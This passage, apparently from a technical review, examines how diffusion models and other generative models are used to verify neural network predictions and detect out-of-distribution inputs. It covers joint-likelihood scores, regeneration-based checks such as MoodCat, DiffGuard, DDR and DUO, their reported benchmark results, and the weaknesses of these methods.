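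Raonić and colleagues set the cut-off by scoring a few pairs from the training distribution (32 in the wave experiment described below). They flag any new prediction whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of these scores. If the scores were normally distributed, this rule would flag about 7% of in-distribution cases. The cut-off was too strict with only 4 pairs and became more stable as the number grew to 128.

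Conformal prediction, a more formal alternative, sets the cut-off at a quantile of scores from held-out cases, so that a chosen share of true outputs will pass if new cases come from the same distribution. *TRACE* (2026) combines this with a diffusion model of p(y|x), and scores a candidate output by how accurately the model predicts noise added to that output.

### A bound on the error

Raonić and colleagues motivate the score with a bound that links a prediction's error to its joint likelihood. Let ℓ be the error, and suppose that its average over the training distribution is at most ε, a small number. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can greatly exceed its average. For any α between 0 and 1,

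P(ℓ > ε^α) ≤ ε / ε^α = ε^(1−α)

With ε = 0.0001 and α = ½, at most 1% of cases have an error above 0.01. In all other cases, ℓ ≤ ε^α. If the density p(x,y) is at most 1, multiplying ℓ by it can't make ℓ larger, so ℓ·p(x,y) ≤ ε^α as well. Dividing by the density and taking logarithms gives

log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x,y)

This formula contains the true output y, which the user doesn't know. Raonić and colleagues assume that log p(x,y) changes smoothly with y, so that ŷ can replace y at the cost of a small correction if the two are close:

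log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x,ŷ) + a small correction

The bound's derivation gives no reason to expect errors to shrink as the likelihood rises, although the bound seems to explain why they should. By Markov's inequality, ℓ ≤ ε^α already holds in the same cases, whatever their likelihood. The likelihood enters the formula only because this limit is then divided by the density, which loosens it when the density is below 1. At a density of 0.01, for instance, the new bound allows an error 100 times as large as the old one.

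The step fails altogether if the density is above 1. A density is a probability per unit of volume and has no upper limit. For example, numbers spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 have a density of 10. In the conference version of the paper, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) plot log-likelihoods from about 14 to 24 for the wave experiment, so even the lowest density is more than a million. One of their examples has a log-likelihood of 19.78 and an error of 0.097. Without the correction term, the bound would limit that error to about 0.000000003. Dividing the density by its maximum value M would repair the step, but would add log M to the right-hand side and again leave a bound no tighter than ℓ ≤ ε^α.

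The bound also assumes that a well-behaved joint density exists. In the wave and fluid experiments, the initial state determines the later state exactly, so the true pairs lie on a surface within the space of all possible pairs and have no ordinary density in that space. The diffusion model returns finite values because it blurs the surface slightly.

Even a repaired bound would not cover OOD inputs, which matter most here. The 99% in the example is a share of cases from the training distribution, and OOD inputs may all belong to the remaining 1% or lie outside the distribution entirely. Replacing y with ŷ is also valid only if the prediction is already nearly right. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, a prediction with a low likelihood may still be very accurate. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic, acknowledge that its assumptions may fail, and rely on experiments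 to support the method.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) justify likelihood thresholds differently in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showing that ranking cases by their in-distribution density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD cases are spread uniformly. An ideal detector compares a case's probability density among in-distribution cases with its density among OOD cases. If the OOD density is uniform, the second value is the same for every case, so only the first affects the ranking. But a trained network's wrong predictions are unlikely to be spread uniformly, because they tend to resemble real outputs.

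Raonić and colleagues use two small experiments to give a more convincing reason for the method to work. They split the score into log p(x) + log p(y|x). The first term is low where training inputs are rare, and networks tend to do badly with few examples. When one region of a simple problem had a tenth as many training examples as another, errors there were 3 to 10 times as large.

To examine the second term, they trained a network on a curve that oscillates slowly for negative inputs and very fast for positive ones, with the same number of examples from each half. The network fitted the slow half well, but in the fast half it predicted roughly the average. The diffusion model didn't fit the fast oscillations either. It spread its density over the whole area they cover, which lowered the likelihood of every prediction there. The score is informative here because the predictor and the verifier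 fit the same inputs poorly.

### Waves, fluids, humidity and brain scans

In the main experiments, Raonić and colleagues compared each prediction with the true output and classed its error as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on the pairs used to set the cut-off. To compute the AUROC, they counted predictions with large errors as bad and the rest as good. This tests whether the verifier can judge the quality of predictions, whereas many OOD experiments only test whether it can tell which dataset an input came from.

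The table gives results in per cent. The third column shows the best of four other scores that Raonić and colleagues computed from the same diffusion model. One of these, the curvature of the path from data to noise, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), which applied it to inputs alone. The last column shows the share of large errors that passed the joint-likelihood check. Raonić and colleagues list this share as the "false discovery rate". Their "false positive rate" counts the same cases but divides by all test cases, so it is lower.

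| Experiment | AUROC, joint likelihood | AUROC, best other score | Large errors that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 93.6 | 94.6 | 12.6 |
| Navier–Stokes, one training family | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Navier–Stokes, mixed training (NS-MIX) | 99.2 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Humidity forecast | 99.2 | 99.8 | 4.6 |
| Brain tumours | 80.8 | 80.8 | 25.3 |

The joint likelihood has the best average AUROC, at 94.5% compared with 92.7% for the curvature score. Almost all of this lead comes from NS-MIX. Over the other four experiments, the joint likelihood averages 93.4% and the next-best score 93.1%. The results therefore support modelling the input and output together more strongly than they support using likelihood rather than another score from the same model.

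#### Waves

In the wave experiment, a network predicts the later shape of a two-dimensional wave from its initial shape. Each initial shape is a sum of K × K sine patterns, and a higher value of the parameter r makes the finer patterns weaker. The 1,000 training examples had K between 20 and 28 and r between 0.75 and 0.85. The test examples covered wider ranges, with K between 16 and 32 and r between 0.675 and 0.925. The cases with the lowest likelihoods had a low r and usually a high K, so they contained more fine detail than the training examples. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) describes the same weakness in neural operators, networks that map one function to another. They can fail badly when test inputs concentrate their energy at frequencies that the training data covered poorly.

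The published rates imply that about 32% of the test predictions had large errors and that the verifier flagged about 38% of all test predictions. Just over a quarter of the flagged predictions had small errors, so a low likelihood was often a false alarm.

Raonić and colleagues also used this experiment to compare their verifier with two methods that estimate uncertainty from the predictor itself. MC-Dropout repeats the prediction several times, switching off random units in the predictor each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Rate-In does the same but adapts the share of units it switches off. With a predictor retrained to use dropout, the joint likelihood reached an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with at most 81.6% for Rate-In and 64.2% for MC-Dropout.

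The gap is large, but MC-Dropout performed best with only two runs and fell to 52.6% with 32, which is odd because more runs should give a steadier measure of the variation. The dropout setup may have been poorly suited to the task. The comparison also covers only one task and does not include ensembles, so it is weak evidence about in-model uncertainty in general.

#### Fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. For NS-MIX, Raonić and colleagues trained both networks on 18,000 simulated flows that started from sine patterns, Gaussian vortices or shear layers, in which neighbouring bands of fluid move in opposite directions. The researchers tested the system on these three types of initial conditions and three others. The score averages the likelihoods of two predictions, one that reaches the final time in a single step and one that takes several shorter steps.

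The predictor made large errors on the sine family despite having trained on it, and Raonić and colleagues left the family out when they set the cut-offs. The verifier then flagged these flows as OOD, although they were in-distribution by the usual definition. A user would want a warning about such predictions, but the decision to leave the family out depended on knowing that its errors were large.

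Including sine patterns in the pairs used to set the likelihood cut-off and the error limit could have changed the outcome. The published examples have log-likelihoods of 5.47 for vortices, 5.48 for shear layers and 4.99 for sine patterns. If these values were typical and each family supplied a third of the pairs, the likelihood cut-off would be about 5.13. A smoother sine flow with a log-likelihood of 5.26, which the verifier flagged in the experiment, would then pass. The AUROC doesn't depend on this cut-off, but it does depend on the error limit, which would also have risen.

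A user who has about 64 test cases with known outputs can fit an exponential curve to their scores and errors, then use it to estimate errors from later scores. This worked well for some flows, such as one shear layer, where the estimate was 0.027 and the actual error was 0.019. For the sine flow, the estimate was 0.578, with a stated margin of 0.022, but the actual error was 0.451.

#### Humidity

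The humidity forecaster was trained on South American data from 2016 to 2021. Raonić and colleagues tested its 12-hour forecasts on data from 2023 for South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa, and Asia. The verifier flagged all the forecasts for Africa and Asia and most of those for Australia and Oceania.

The AUROC of 99.2% may be due in large part to differences between regions. The published rates imply that about three quarters of the test forecasts had large errors, roughly the share that three of four equally represented regions would contribute. A detector that only recognised South America could therefore have scored nearly as well. Distinguishing good from bad forecasts within one region would be a harder test.

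#### Brain scans

In the last experiment, a network marked tumour pixels in slices of brain scans. It was trained on one type of MRI scan from patients with high-grade tumours. The tests used new patients with such tumours, a second type of MRI scan, patients with low-grade tumours, and slices seen from the side. The verification method had an AUROC of 80.8% and accepted a quarter of the predictions with large errors.

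After comparing three settings on the test scans, Raonić and colleagues moved the cut-off to only 0.25 standard deviations below the median. The verifier then caught 74.3% of the worst failures, such as a mask that missed the tumour entirely. A cut-off at the median would have caught 82.7% but raised more false alarms.

The method worked here only after the diffusion model's training was changed. Most pixels in a correct mask show no tumour, so an empty mask is a common and simple pattern. At first, many predictions with the highest likelihoods were empty masks for slices that did contain a tumour. Replacing the background pixels with weak noise during training corrected this, but required knowing which pixels were background.

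### When the input alone gives no warning

On NS-MIX, Raonić and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the inputs alone and used log p(x) as the score. The verifier sorted 40.4% of cases correctly with this score, compared with 94.7% with the joint likelihood, and it passed 51.8% of large errors, compared with 2.4%. With each of four other scores based on the input alone, it passed at least 97% of large errors.

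The sine flows again explain much of the failure. They received the highest values of p(x), which was reasonable because the training data contained many similar inputs. But it was hard to predict how these flows would develop, and a model of the inputs contains no information about that. The joint model learned from both the initial and the later states, so its score could reflect the difficulty of the task.

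Raonić and colleagues report this comparison only for NS-MIX, so it shows that p(x) can miss bad predictions but not how often. In *TASTE* (2026), Kozyra and Reinert found related evidence in a simpler setting. When they shifted two-dimensional test inputs in various directions, a predictor's error depended strongly on the direction and was greatest where the predictor was most sensitive, while a score based on input density hardly changed. Their method combines a density model with the predictor's gradients, so it needs access to the predictor's internals.

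### How the joint likelihood differs from p(x|y)

The joint likelihood p(x,y) is related to the p(x|y) of a Deep Verifier Network by log p(x,y) = log p(x|y) + log p(y). When a classifier's labels are equally common, log p(y) is constant, so the two scores rank all cases identically, provided that both models are perfect.

In regression, some outputs are much more common than others, and ranking predictions by p(x, y) can give a different order from ranking them by p(x|y). Suppose 90% of days are calm and 5% are stormy. Steady air pressure followed by a calm day occurs on 54% of all days, and falling pressure followed by a storm on 4%, so the joint probability is far higher for the calm forecast. But p(x|y) is higher for the storm, because falling pressure precedes 80% of storms (4/5), while steady pressure precedes only 60% of calm days (54/90). The joint score thus penalises a correct forecast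 of a rare event, which may be the forecast that people most need. Its advantage is that it also gives low scores to outputs that almost never occur, for which p(x|y) is hard to estimate because the training data contain so few examples.

A wrong prediction can also lower the score more when the output is larger. A humidity map of 128 × 128 points contains 16,384 values. Suppose that the uncertainty at each point is Gaussian and independent of the others, and that a forecast misses the most likely value by half a standard deviation everywhere. Each point then lowers log p(y|x) by only 0.125 nats, but together they lower it by 2,048 nats. This drop is comparable to the variation in log p(x), whereas a plausible wrong label lowers the score by only a few nats. Neighbouring points on real maps are strongly correlated, so the actual effect would be smaller.

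A larger effect is useful only if better predictions get higher scores. In the same Gaussian example, the forecast with the highest density is the average of all possible maps, which is smoother than any real map. The humidity forecasts were indeed too smooth, and the empty tumour masks show that a simple but wrong output can get a high likelihood. Scores also can't show which of several predictors is best. In the wave experiment, one network received higher likelihoods than two others but made larger errors.

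### Using the classifier's own probabilities

Raonić and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers by adding the label to the image as a fourth channel. For CIFAR-10, this channel repeats the same number 1,024 times, which makes the label take up more of the input but adds no information.

This version failed when Raonić and colleagues entered only the classifier's top label. The class with the highest accuracy had the lowest median likelihood, and SVHN photographs of house numbers, which were all labeled wrongly, generally scored higher than CIFAR-10 images. They therefore filled the label channel by drawing a label for each pixel at random, using the classifier's softmax probabilities. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99%, about 10 of the 1,024 pixels will have another label, compared with about 410 at 60%. Because every training image had a uniform label channel, a mixed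 one should lower the likelihood.

Raonić and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with only a tenth of the usual number of truck images in the training data. Classes with lower accuracy now had lower likelihoods, and trucks had the lowest of both. SVHN images no longer scored higher than CIFAR-10 images, but the two groups still overlapped. The groups separated more clearly when the researchers kept only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence, which requires knowing the true labels.

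The improvement came from the classifier's own confidence, so this verifier is not fully independent of the network it checks. If the classifier is confidently wrong, the label channel is almost uniform and the random labels don't reveal the error. The diffusion model must then detect the mismatch between label and image on its own. This seems to have worked for a mislabelled truck that Raonić and colleagues show, but they report no AUROC for classification and no comparison with MSP, which uses the same confidence without a second model.

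## Regenerating the input from the prediction and comparing the two

A verifier can test a prediction by giving a generative model the predicted label, usually with some information from the input, and comparing the generated image with the original. This doesn't require computing a likelihood. The two images should look alike if the label is right. But if a classifier labels a violin as a plane, the generated image should look more like a plane. This change in content, called semantic mismatch, suggests that the prediction is wrong.

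The approach seems to avoid a weakness of the Deep Verifier Network, in which a clear sky can raise the likelihood of a mislabelled plane far above that of a correctly labelled truck. When a verifier compares an image with a regenerated version, the same sky should appear in both, so most of its influence should cancel out.

The main difficulty is deciding how much of the original input to give the generator. If it receives everything, it can copy the input and ignore the label, so its output can match the input even when the label is wrong. If it receives only the label "plane", it draws a different plane from the one in the photograph, and the comparison fails even though the label is correct.

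### Rebuilding a scene from its segmentation map

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a label such as "road", "person" or "pole" to every pixel. The map contains the position and outline of every object, so a generator can rebuild the scene from the map alone. In *Synthesize then Compare* (2020), Xia, Zhang and colleagues used this approach to find segmentation errors in street scenes and medical scans. They credit Lis, Nakka and colleagues with pioneering the idea in 2019 as a way to detect unexpected objects on roads.

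The generator belongs to a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two competing networks. The generator turns label maps into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs. Xia and colleagues trained the cGAN on true label maps and the matching photographs. Checking a new photograph x takes three steps:

1. The segmentation network M predicts a map, ŷ = M(x).
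2. The generator G turns the map into an image, x̂ = G(ŷ).
3. A comparison module measures how x̂ differs from x.

If M labels a person as a pole, G draws a pole, and the difference between the images shows where the error is.

Xia and colleagues trained another network to compare the photograph with the regenerated image. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because the predicted map does not record details such as the colour of a car or the weather, so the images can differ even where the labels are correct. The network receives both images and the predicted map, and estimates which pixels have wrong labels. It also estimates the intersection over union (IoU) for each class, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. To collect examples of real mistakes, Xia and colleagues split the training set into four parts, trained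 M on three of them at a time and recorded its errors on the fourth. They used these errors to train the comparison network but not the generator.

The main test used two segmentation networks and Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The table gives results in per cent. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrongly labelled pixels, and the last column is the correlation between estimated and true IoU. "Direct prediction" uses the same comparison network without the regenerated image.

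| Segmentation network | Method | AUPR | AUROC | FPR@95 | IoU correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8 | MSP | 50.3 | 91.5 | 25.3 | – |
| FCN-8 | Direct prediction | 52.2 | 92.6 | 22.3 | 58.3 |
| FCN-8 | With regenerated image | 55.5 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepLab-v2 | MSP | 48.5 | 92.3 | 24.4 | – |
| DeepLab-v2 | Direct prediction | 48.8 | 92.9 | 21.6 | 60.9 |
| DeepLab-v2 | With regenerated image | 50.0 | 93.0 | 21.7 | 64.1 |

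The regenerated image helps modestly. It raises the AUPR by 3.4 points for one network and 1.2 for the other, and the AUROC by less than half a point. FPR@95 gets slightly worse, perhaps because the generator draws some correctly segmented regions badly. The AUPR gain from the regenerated image is still larger than the gain from training a network on real errors, since direct prediction beats MSP by only 1.9 and 0.3 points. On the other measures, most of the improvement over earlier methods comes from that training. For FCN-8, an older check based on a VAE had an IoU correlation of only 21.8%. Direct prediction raised this to 58.3%, and the regenerated image added another 4.2 points.

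The comparison network transfers between predictors. After training on DeepLab-v2's errors, it detected FCN-8's errors with an AUPR of 53.1%, close to the 55.5% it reached after training on FCN-8's own errors.

Xia and colleagues also used the method to estimate the quality of each segmentation on 81 three-dimensional scans of pancreatic tumours. Its estimates had a correlation of 61.1% with the true quality, compared with 63.4% for a VAE that had learned what tumour masks usually look like. Combining the two raised the correlation to 68.0%, probably because the VAE checks whether a mask has a plausible shape, while regeneration checks whether it fits the scan.

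In the last experiment, Xia and colleagues looked for unfamiliar objects in street scenes. The test images contained 250 types of object absent from the training data. A predicted map can contain only known labels, so the regenerated street contains only known objects, and anything unfamiliar should disappear or turn into something else. They compared the original and regenerated images using the segmentation network's own features at each pixel.

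On its own, this comparison had an AUROC of 81.9%, below the 87.7% of MSP, because flaws in the generated images caused many false alarms. Its AUPR was better, at 8.1% compared with 6.6%. Xia and colleagues then ignored the comparison wherever the segmentation network gave its label a probability above 99.9%, and used one minus that probability as the anomaly score instead. This raised the AUROC to 88.5% and lowered FPR@95 from 46.0% to 28.4%, but it removes the check where the network is most confident. If the network labels a stray sofa as road with a probability of 99.95%, the sofa gets an anomaly score of 0.0005, however different the regenerated image looks.

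### Hiding part of the image

A class label contains much less information than a segmentation map, so a generator that checks a classifier must also see some of the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu, 2022) proposed MoodCat, a system that masks a random 10% to 30% of the image and generates a complete new image to fit the predicted label.

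An encoder compresses the masked image into a latent code, much as in a VAE, and a decoder generates an image from the code and the label. The label controls how the decoder scales its internal signals, so it can affect the whole image. During training, the decoder receives the true label and learns to reproduce the original image, and feedback from a discriminator trains it to make its output realistic. When the label is correct, a visible wing may be enough for the decoder to restore the rest of a bird. If a classifier labels a car as a stop sign, the decoder should generate something more like a stop sign.

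MoodCat then scores the difference in three ways. LPIPS and DISTS are existing measures that compare images through the features of a pre-trained network, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels. The third scorer is a network that Yang and colleagues trained for the task. Each training example pairs an image with a version generated from either its true label (a good example) or a random wrong label (a bad example). This training requires no OOD images. MoodCat rejects the input if any of the three scorers flags it.

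With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, MoodCat's average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 91.4%, compared with 82.0% for ODIN and 83.8% for the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's logits as log Σ exp(f_k). MoodCat was also more consistent. Its lowest AUROC on the six datasets was 89.9%, while the energy score's lowest was 79.7%.

These results depend on the label. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images fell from 89.6% to 63.6%. With the two datasets' roles reversed, it fell from 87.8% to 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

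It is less clear that the generated image is essential. The trained scorer alone achieved an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 73.9% for LPIPS and 72.1% for DISTS. Its inputs are the original image, the label and the generated image. Because it was trained on right and wrong labels, it may have learned to judge directly whether an image fits its label, as a second classifier would. AUROC dropped steeply when the label was removed from the generator, but this doesn't settle whether the generated image is needed, because the change also removes the wrong-label examples that the scorer learns from. A test without the generated image, like Xia and colleagues' direct prediction, would help, but the main ablations don't include one. Masking had little effect, raising AUROC from 90.8% to 91.8%.

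MoodCat compares whole images, including the parts that the generator could see and copy. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a system for detecting counterfeit product labels. The labels carry a black-and-white pattern, and the manufacturer keeps the digital template. A diffusion model receives a scan of the printed pattern, the type of printer and the template with half of its pixels hidden in a checkerboard pattern, and it fills in the hidden half. A second pass swaps the halves. Only the hidden pixels count towards the reconstruction error, so copying the visible ones can't lower it.

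This method separated genuine from counterfeit patterns with an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 96.2% for the best of the older methods that Atoki and colleagues adapted. With a threshold set using only genuine patterns, it accepted 1.0% of counterfeits and rejected 10.1% of genuine patterns. The task is easier than checking a classifier in one respect, because the correct template is known. It also differs in how the printer type is chosen. The method runs the diffusion model with each known printer type and selects the one that gives the lowest error, instead of using a separate predictor.

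### Turning the image into noise and back

According to *DiffGuard* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), MoodCat's approach can't be extended to ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, because a cGAN is hard to train when the image and the label may conflict. DiffGuard instead uses an existing diffusion model, without further training, to turn the input into noise and then denoise it towards the predicted label.

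#### Inversion

Adding random noise would destroy details of the original that the verifier needs for the comparison. DiffGuard therefore uses a deterministic procedure called DDIM inversion. At each step t, the diffusion model estimates the noise ε(x_t) in the current image x_t, which also gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε(x_t)) / √α_t

The procedure then mixes the two estimates again, with slightly more noise:

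x_{t+1} = √α_{t+1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t+1}) · ε(x_t)

The number α_t falls as the noise grows. Because no step is random, running the procedure backwards approximately restores the original picture. The noisy version therefore still contains the picture's layout, although a person could no longer see it.

#### The classifier's gradients

On the way back, DiffGuard pushes the image towards the predicted label y by changing the noise estimate:

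ε̂ = ε(x_t) − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(y|x_t)

The gradient points towards the pixel changes that would make the label more probable, and s sets how strongly the image is pushed towards the label. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would push the image away from the label.) If the image already fits the label, the changes should be small.

Diffusion models normally take this gradient from a classifier trained on noisy images. But one such classifier's predictions differed from those of the ResNet-50 that DiffGuard was protecting on nearly 35% of ImageNet validation images. An image changed to fit a label under one network may not fit it under the other, so DiffGuard takes the gradient from the protected classifier itself. Because that classifier was trained on clean images, DiffGuard gives it the estimate x̂₀ instead of the noisy x_t. The resulting gradients were weak and spread out. Covering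 random patches of x̂₀ made them stronger, and gradients from different coverings can be added together.

Without either measure, the average AUROC on ImageNet was 55.6%. Covering patches alone raised it to 71.8%, using x̂₀ alone raised it to 75.2%, and combining the two raised it to 76.6%. However, DiffGuard needs access to the classifier's gradients, while MoodCat needs only the predicted label.

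#### Early stopping

When an image is very noisy, even x̂₀ is too vague for the classifier to recognise anything. DiffGuard therefore stops the inversion once the noisy image differs from the original by a set amount, typically about three fifths of the way to pure noise. In-distribution images reached this point sooner than OOD images, so they went through fewer steps and stayed closer to the original, while the label influenced OOD images for longer. Part of DiffGuard's success may therefore come from how quickly an image degrades, which doesn't depend on whether its label is right.

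The results depend on where the inversion stops. Gao and colleagues tried two stopping thresholds for PSNR, a measure of pixel error. Raising the threshold from 5.89 to 6.39 dB increased the average AUROC from 60.0% to 66.2%.

#### Activation maps

Some diffusion models accept a label as an input and don't need a classifier's gradient. They estimate the noise with the label and without it, and exaggerate the difference by a factor ω:

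ε̃ = ε(x_t, ∅) + ω · [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

A small ω may leave a wrongly labelled image almost unchanged, while a large one also distorts correctly labelled images. To ease this trade-off, DiffGuard applies the label only to the parts of the image that mattered most for the prediction. It finds them with a class activation map, which shows how strongly each region supported the classifier's label, and rebuilds the rest of the image without the label. A correctly labelled image of a dog should then still show a dog in front of the same background, while an image of a violin labelled "plane" should change where the classifier found evidence of a plane.

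#### Results

To compare the original and generated images, DiffGuard uses the classifier's logits for CIFAR-10 and DISTS for ImageNet. Gao and colleagues focused on near-OOD data, which resemble the training images but belong to other classes. The CIFAR-10 columns below show averages over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the ImageNet columns show averages over four datasets. All values are percentages.

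| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR@95 | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 87.41 | 48.11 | 73.43 | 73.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.55 | 49.19 | 80.83 | 71.70 |
| Deep ensembles | 90.64 | 52.92 | – | – |
| DiffNB | 90.78 | 49.56 | – | – |
| DiffGuard | 90.88 | 49.08 | 76.64 | 79.36 |
| DiffGuard with deep ensembles | 91.19 | 48.78 | – | – |
| DiffGuard with nearest neighbours | – | – | 82.87 | 63.37 |

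The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance between an input's features in the classifier and those of the closest training images. Deep ensembles combine several separately trained classifiers. DiffNB uses the same diffusion model as DiffGuard but compares an image with denoised versions of itself.

On CIFAR-10, DiffGuard leads the other methods, but its 0.1-point lead over DiffNB is too small to matter, although Gao and colleagues attribute it to semantic mismatch. On ImageNet, DiffGuard alone does worse than nearest neighbours. Gao and colleagues write that it beats every baseline on Species, one of the four ImageNet test sets, but in their own table its AUROC there is 73.2%, compared with 76.4% for nearest neighbours.

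The best evidence for DiffGuard comes from combining it with another method and using DiffGuard only when that method is not confident. Adding DiffGuard to nearest neighbours raised the ImageNet AUROC by 2 points and lowered FPR@95 by 8, so the regenerated images seem to provide some information that distances between the classifier's features do not. DiffGuard also did far better in a hypothetical test where all in-distribution images had their true labels, which suggests that the classifier's ordinary mistakes limit DiffGuard's performance.

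### Why an unfamiliar image may be easy to rebuild

An older and simpler method ignores the label. It damages an image, uses a generative model to repair it, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). This assumes that a model can rebuild only the kind of image it was trained on.

The assumption often fails. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested two such methods from 2023 on the same ImageNet task as DiffGuard, and both performed close to random guessing. DDPM-OOD, which adds noise and removes it, had an average AUROC of 49.3%, and LMD, which hides parts of the image and fills them in, reached 54.5%.

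Reconstruction error can even be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) used it alone to detect SVHN photographs of house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 14.8%, which means the model usually reconstructed house numbers better than CIFAR-10 images.

Better training would not necessarily help, because a perfect denoiser can have the same problem. Let p be the in-distribution data and q the OOD data. The ideal denoiser for p, D_p, takes a noisy image and returns the average of all the clean images from p that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. D_q does the same for q. When the verifier applies D_p to an OOD image x, the error splits into two parts:

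x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p)

For any given noisy image, the first part averages to zero, because D_q is the average of the possible originals. The cross term therefore vanishes when the error is squared and averaged, which leaves

E_q‖x − D_p‖² = E_q‖x − D_q‖² + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

The first term measures how hard OOD images are to denoise even with the right model, and the second is the penalty for using the wrong one. The penalty is never negative, but a detector has to compare the total with the error on in-distribution images, E_p‖x − D_p‖². Suppose this error is 10 for varied photographs, while house numbers, which are simpler, have an error of only 4 with their own ideal denoiser. If using the wrong model adds 2, the house numbers have a total error of 6, so they look more familiar than the photographs.

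Javid and colleagues estimated these terms with trained models, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage.

#### Adding the sensitivity of features

Javid and colleagues' system, DUO, keeps the reconstruction error but adds a second signal, the sensitivity to small shifts in a point's position. In their artificial example, the in-distribution data lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD data lie halfway between them. When there is a lot of noise, the denoiser can't determine which sheet a point came from, so it predicts a position near the middle. This is almost right for OOD points and wrong for in-distribution ones, so the OOD points have the lower reconstruction error. But a small shift towards either sheet makes that sheet more probable, and this effect is strongest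 near the middle, so the second signal still identifies the OOD points.

In a real diffusion model, DUO adds noise to the image, shifts the result slightly in 32 random directions and records the response in one of the network's intermediate layers. The sensitivity score is the total strength of the response along its three dominant directions. DUO standardises both signals on in-distribution images and adds them:

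S = γ · z_R + (1 − γ) · z_J

Here z_R is the reconstruction error and z_J is the sensitivity. DUO chooses the layer and the weight γ using rotated and flipped versions of in-distribution images held out from training, so the choice requires no OOD images.

The main test used 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, a dataset of faces. Reconstruction error alone had an average AUROC of 70.4%, sensitivity alone 85.6%, and the combination 89.7%. The best earlier method reached 83.8%. The AUROC for detecting SVHN house numbers with the CIFAR-10 model rose from 14.8% to 98.6%. On four near-OOD pairings, the average was 83.5%, compared with 79.4% for the best earlier method.

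DUO improves on plain reconstruction, but it doesn't use the predicted label, so it scores the input rather than the prediction. A photograph of a panda gets the same score whether the classifier calls it a panda or a gibbon. The missing label may also limit OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, DUO had an AUROC of only 65.7%, compared with the 85.9% reported in 2022 for MoodCat without extra training data. The test sets were not identical, but a 20-point gap is hard to explain by that alone. The two datasets have similar textures and lighting and differ mainly in which objects they show, a difference that a label can expose.

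### Choosing what to compare

Differences in how easy images are to rebuild remain a problem when the label is used. Fang and colleagues point out that a detailed photograph can differ visibly from its regenerated version even when the label is right, while an OOD image with familiar textures may hardly change. They attribute this to the way the images are compared and propose comparing them inside the classifier.

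DDR regenerates the image with a diffusion model guided by the predicted label, then runs the original and regenerated images through the classifier. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between their features and the ratio of their energy scores. An OOD image should become more like a known class when regenerated, so the original should have a lower energy score than the regenerated version. DDR also removes unusual variation from the regenerated image's features by keeping only the directions that account for 90% of the variation in the training data. This step raised the average AUROC on ImageNet from 80.5% to 84.7%.

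That is 8 points above DiffGuard and 2 points above DiffGuard combined with nearest neighbours. Fang and colleagues could not apply such combinations to another classifier, because neither DiffGuard's paper nor its code describes them in enough detail. DDR also did better with the label than without it, which supports regenerating the image from the prediction.

DDR's advantage over methods that use only the classifier is less certain. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method that measures distances between normalised features, reached 84.3% with the same ResNet-50, 0.4 points below DDR. The gap was larger with a DenseNet-121, where DDR reached 85.9% and Mahalanobis++ reached 80.1%. DDR also had a better FPR@95 with both networks.

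Comparing images by the classifier's own features makes the check less independent. If those features don't capture what distinguishes a violin from a plane, the comparison may miss a difference that anyone would notice. DiffGuard's test on CIFAR-10 and Xia and colleagues' search for unfamiliar objects have the same weakness.

### Recent checks on segmentations and vision-language answers

A verifier can also keep the input fixed and regenerate the prediction. *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy* (2026) does this for the outlines of organs that radiation should spare. It adds strong noise to the outline but leaves the CT scan intact. A diffusion model then rebuilds the outline to fit the scan. A map of the distances between the old and new outlines shows where the original may be wrong.

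Leaving the scan intact matters because the verifier needs fine anatomical detail to judge a boundary. Adding noise to the scan would destroy that detail, and a VAE that compresses the scan and the outline into the same code may lose it too. The diffusion model detected simulated boundary errors more consistently than such a VAE, but it needed four reconstructions, each taking 4.6 seconds compared with the VAE's 0.5. With so much noise on the outline, the model has to rely largely on the scan, so the check resembles comparing the outline with one from another segmentation network. Real errors may also be harder to detect than simulated ones, particularly if both networks perform poorly on the same scans.

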